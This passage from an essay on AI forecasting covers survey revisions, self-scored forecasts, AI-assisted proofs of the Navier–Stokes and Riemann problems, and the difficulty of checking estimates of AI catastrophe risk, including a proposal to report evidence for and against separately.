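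This looks like the convergence that shared evidence should produce. The superforecasters had expected less of AI than the experts had, AI then did more than they expected, and they revised their forecasts about twice as much as the experts did. But the institute also publishes the panel's answers, so some superforecasters may have changed their forecasts because they saw what the experts thought.

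About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first answer, while 15% gave an answer more than one level higher and 11% gave one more than one level lower. One level is the distance from credit cards to electricity, so someone in the 74% could have moved most of that distance, and the figure doesn't show that most people ignored the evidence. The 11% are harder to explain, given how much AI improved in those nine months. Some may have had good reasons to expect less, but others may have just given a different rough answer to a vague question.

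The scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad. An AI that cured every disease and one that killed a tenth of humanity could be at the same level, so two forecasters might both answer 9 and disagree completely about the danger. LEAP asked separately whether AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years would be positive. The superforecasters had moved towards the experts on how much AI will matter, but they were still more optimistic about its effect. About 70% of them expected it to be somewhat or very positive, compared with 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public.

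AI nearly reached the level forecast in one of the survey's questions while the survey was still open. The median expert forecast that by the end of 2026 an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began on 20 April. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model to its results, at 3.1 hours.

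### Forecasters who marked their own work

Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, has publicly scored his own forecasts. In March 2025 he argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of believing company hype. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) concludes that he had expected progress to be slower than it was. As a member of LEAP, he had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year early and 94% by September 2026.

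Todd gives two reasons for his errors. First, AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast halfway between the fast trend and the slow one, but the fast trend continued. Second, he misjudged how benchmark scores grow. He now thinks a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, because each doubles the score. Someone who expected another gain of about two points after a rise from 2% to 4% would have been badly wrong.

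His errors went in both directions. He expected the leading AI companies' annual revenue to reach $225 billion by the end of 2026, which now looks too high. He also expected the wider economy to carry on much as normal, and so far it has.

Todd applied the same test to other people. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. He writes that anyone who had read the leaders' "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done fairly well. So salesmanship doesn't fully explain the gap between the leaders and LEAP's experts in 2025, at least for forecasts of the next year or two. But Todd chose which forecasts to score, and he scored them over 18 months of unusually rapid progress, which favored anyone who habitually predicts rapid progress.

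He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with real progress running at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. But *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, regularly revises its dates, and in mid-2026 it moved them slightly earlier. One milestone is an AI so good at programming that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. If progress runs at three quarters of the pace in *AI 2027*, that AI would arrive in mid-2027. The project also clarified that its dates now assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. Its members had previously handled this in different ways, so the old and new dates are not fully comparable.

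### The Millennium Prize Problems

The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. In 2025, LEAP asked experts whether AI would solve one of them, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. The median expert gave a 60% chance, according to Murphy and colleagues, while a quarter gave less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. The median researcher in AI Impacts' December 2024 survey was more doubtful, and didn't expect AI to solve a problem of this kind until about 2054, Todd reports. Todd had given it a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. In summer 2026, top forecasters still gave only a 5% chance of it happening that year, according to Astral Codex Ten.

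AI solved a Millennium Prize problem in September. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an internal AI system's proof that the equations for fluid motion can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a dispute over whether outside mathematicians' unpublished work deserved some of the credit.

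On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of a more famous conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. He had worked with Anthropic's model Claude, and said in his announcement that "this time Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

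The communities that maintain the Lean language and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified the proof a day later. IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) prints their full statement. Several independent checking programs accepted the proof, and two tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis rather than a similar claim. The Clay Institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize because it wrote the rules before AI could do this kind of work, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis Leaves Clay Institute Weighing* (2026). The forecasts were about AI's contribution, so the prize decision doesn't affect them.

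Mathematicians had not expected the proof. Terence Tao, one of the most distinguished, had suggested 35 days earlier that one might come in 2050. Jonathan Keating of Oxford told the Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*) that October's proof of a weaker version had been a "colossal shock" and that this one was "several orders of magnitude more shocking".

### What one result can show

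A single success favours an expert who gave it an 81% chance over one who gave it 30%, by a factor of 81/30, or 2.7. Someone who had trusted the two equally would now be about 73% confident that the first was the better judge of this question. The success doesn't refute the second expert, since outcomes given a 30% chance should happen three times in ten.

The date of the success tells us more than the fact that it happened. If each expert thought the chance of success was the same in every year until 2040, then 30% overall works out at about 2.4% a year, 60% at 6% and 81% at 10.5%. Success in roughly the first year should therefore have surprised all three, so even the experts who look best on this question expected it too late. It was still about 4.5 times as likely under the highest forecast as under the lowest. Most experts probably expected the yearly chance to grow as AI improved, which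 would make such an early success even more surprising.

Among thousands of people who make predictions, a few will be right by luck. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi found a post from July 2026 in which someone imagined the hypothesis being proved on 21 November, one day after Alpöge's release. The same person imagined Gödel's incompleteness theorem being proved in February 2027, though mathematicians had proved it long ago. A bet from December 2024 that someone would prove the Riemann hypothesis by the end of 2026 is better evidence of foresight, because the winner had risked money, but it was a single bet and he won only $200.

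Reactions to the proof also show that someone who barely changes their mind after dramatic news isn't necessarily stubborn. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had expected the proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and in 2035 just before the announcement, so they had a lot to revise. The timing surprised Zvi, but he hardly changed his views because earlier advances in mathematics had already changed them. Other people revised their views too much. On one betting market, the odds that someone would settle another Millennium problem, P versus NP, before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% in about a week. Zvi thought 5% had been too low but called the new odds an overreaction.

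People who agree that the proof is correct still disagree about what it implies. Yudkowsky called the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". He expects the same methods to make AI very good at anything people can test definitively, including building better AI. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* says he may be right, but also that this kind of intelligence might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding. In that case, AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

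The proof is therefore evidence against any low P(doom) that depended on AI being unable to make original discoveries. It is much weaker evidence against the view of Narayanan and Kapoor, who already saw a growing gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones, since few tasks are as checkable as a proof in Lean. It is almost no evidence against the view of a sceptic who accepts that AI will become brilliant and expects people to keep control of it.

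### Why long-range forecasts are hard to check

A weather forecaster who often gives a 20% chance of rain can soon check her accuracy by counting how many of those days were wet. An estimate of existential catastrophe can be checked against only one outcome, which provides little evidence of how accurate the estimate was.

Suppose humanity reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe. Clara, who put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12%, had given that outcome a 99.88% chance, and Nora, who put it at 20%, had given it 80%. Survival would favour Clara by a factor of 99.88/80, or about 1.25. The Olympiad result of July 2025 did more to distinguish superforecasters from experts than humanity's survival would to distinguish Clara from Nora. A catastrophe would favour Nora by a factor of about 167, but there might be no survivors to use that evidence. If ten planets like ours all survived, the factor in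 Clara's favour would be about 9, which would start to be useful.

Feedback is also slow. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". A proxy is a question that resolves soon and whose answer gives evidence about a long-run outcome. Even the best proxy that the adversarial collaboration found would have left most of the disagreement between its two sides.

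The tournament's next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by a factor of 9, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09, because both groups thought he probably wouldn't. People who give low odds to dramatic events can therefore be right many times in a row without learning whether their odds were far too low.

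Forecasters also have no settled reference class. Someone forecasting an election can look at dozens of earlier ones, but forecasters of human extinction can't agree whether to start from humanity's long survival or from the fate of other species. Track records are hard to interpret for the same reason. Before treating someone's record of forecasting AI results on mathematics benchmarks as evidence of how reliable her P(doom) is, an outsider has to decide that the two questions are similar enough, and the experts disagree about that too.

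### AI forecasters

AI systems have themselves become very good at short-range forecasting. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its benchmark. On 5 September an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. The winner's developer says he spent less than 150 hours on it.

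Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the claim that AI systems have matched superforecasters. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objections are reasonable. The institute last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024, from people working largely alone, and compared them with forecasts from AI systems that kept improving. An earlier model's forecasts also had a correlation of 0.994 with the betting-market prices it was given, which suggests that it was mostly copying them. The institute itself warned that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

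A live contest avoids the problem of the old baseline. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten of Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by about 20 points.

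These results changed at least one forecaster's mind. In 2025 he maintained that the best language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close. He also believed that judgement matters less than he used to think, because an AI can replace it with research that would take him a week. He says in the piece that he works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

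None of this shows that an AI can forecast an AI catastrophe, since the cup lasts only four months. Astral Codex Ten also reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, the systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, than on ordinary ones. Conditional forecasts of P(doom), such as how much a certain law would reduce it, are the most useful kind for a government.

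Like human forecasters, AI forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. Shortly before the Riemann proof became public, someone asked Claude how likely one was within about 40 days. Zvi reports that Claude answered 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Telling a forecasting AI to reason like someone who expects rapid progress doesn't help much. Experts at the institute told Alexander that the model just raises all its estimates about AI without working out what follows.

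AI might eventually let researchers test long-range forecasting without waiting decades for the results. They could in principle build an AI that knows nothing after a certain date, ask it to forecast the decades that followed, and score it immediately. They can't do this with people, who can't forget the past 30 years. Alexander describes an experiment of this kind as the dream. It would show how well an AI can forecast decades ahead in general, but it couldn't include any examples of human extinction. Clara and Nora would still have to decide whether skill at forecasting wars and economies carries over to a question with no precedent.

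### Reporting the evidence on each side

Because there is so little to check a probability against, some researchers want to ask experts for more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes that policymakers also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The two answers needn't add up to 100%, and any remainder represents ignorance.

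Lohn takes his terms from a branch of mathematics called evidence theory. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and plausibility is what remains of 100% after subtracting the evidence against it. If C is the evidence for a catastrophe and N the evidence against it, he calculates the probability as

p = C / (C + N)

which leaves ignorance out altogether. His most striking example uses the two groups' starting estimates from the adversarial collaboration. He made up the figures for evidence to show what those probabilities might conceal.

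| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.05% | 49.95% | 50% | 0.1% | 50.05% |
| Concerned | 0.05% | 0.15% | 99.8% | 25% | 99.85% |

The two hypothetical groups agree exactly about how strong the case for catastrophe is, but their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because they disagree about the case against it. If the real groups were like this, more arguments for catastrophe would be a waste of time, and they should instead discuss why the sceptics think AI will be safe.

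Lohn doubts that the real groups were quite like this. He treats the concerned participants' comparison with other species as evidence for catastrophe and the sceptics' expectation of slow change as evidence against it. The groups therefore probably differed on both, but nobody asked them questions that would show this.

Separate answers would also help distinguish a considered estimate from a guess, which is impossible from a single P(doom). An expert whose P(doom) is 25% might have 25% evidence for catastrophe, 75% against and no ignorance, or she might have 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. In the second case, a new finding that added 0.3 points to the evidence against would cut her probability from 25% to 14%.

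To use this method, analysts would have to ask experts the extra questions, because the probabilities already published don't separate ignorance from evidence against catastrophe. Suppose one expert is 15% certain of catastrophe, another is 20% certain, and their evidence is independent. The standard rule for combining evidence gives a belief of 32% if everything else is ignorance, but 4.2% if everything else is evidence against catastrophe. Lohn also admits that experts may be worse at judging the strength of evidence on a numerical scale, because they have had more practice at estimating probabilities. He recommends the change mainly because it would communicate risk more clearly, and he thinks policymakers should be as sceptical of these numbers as of P(doom).
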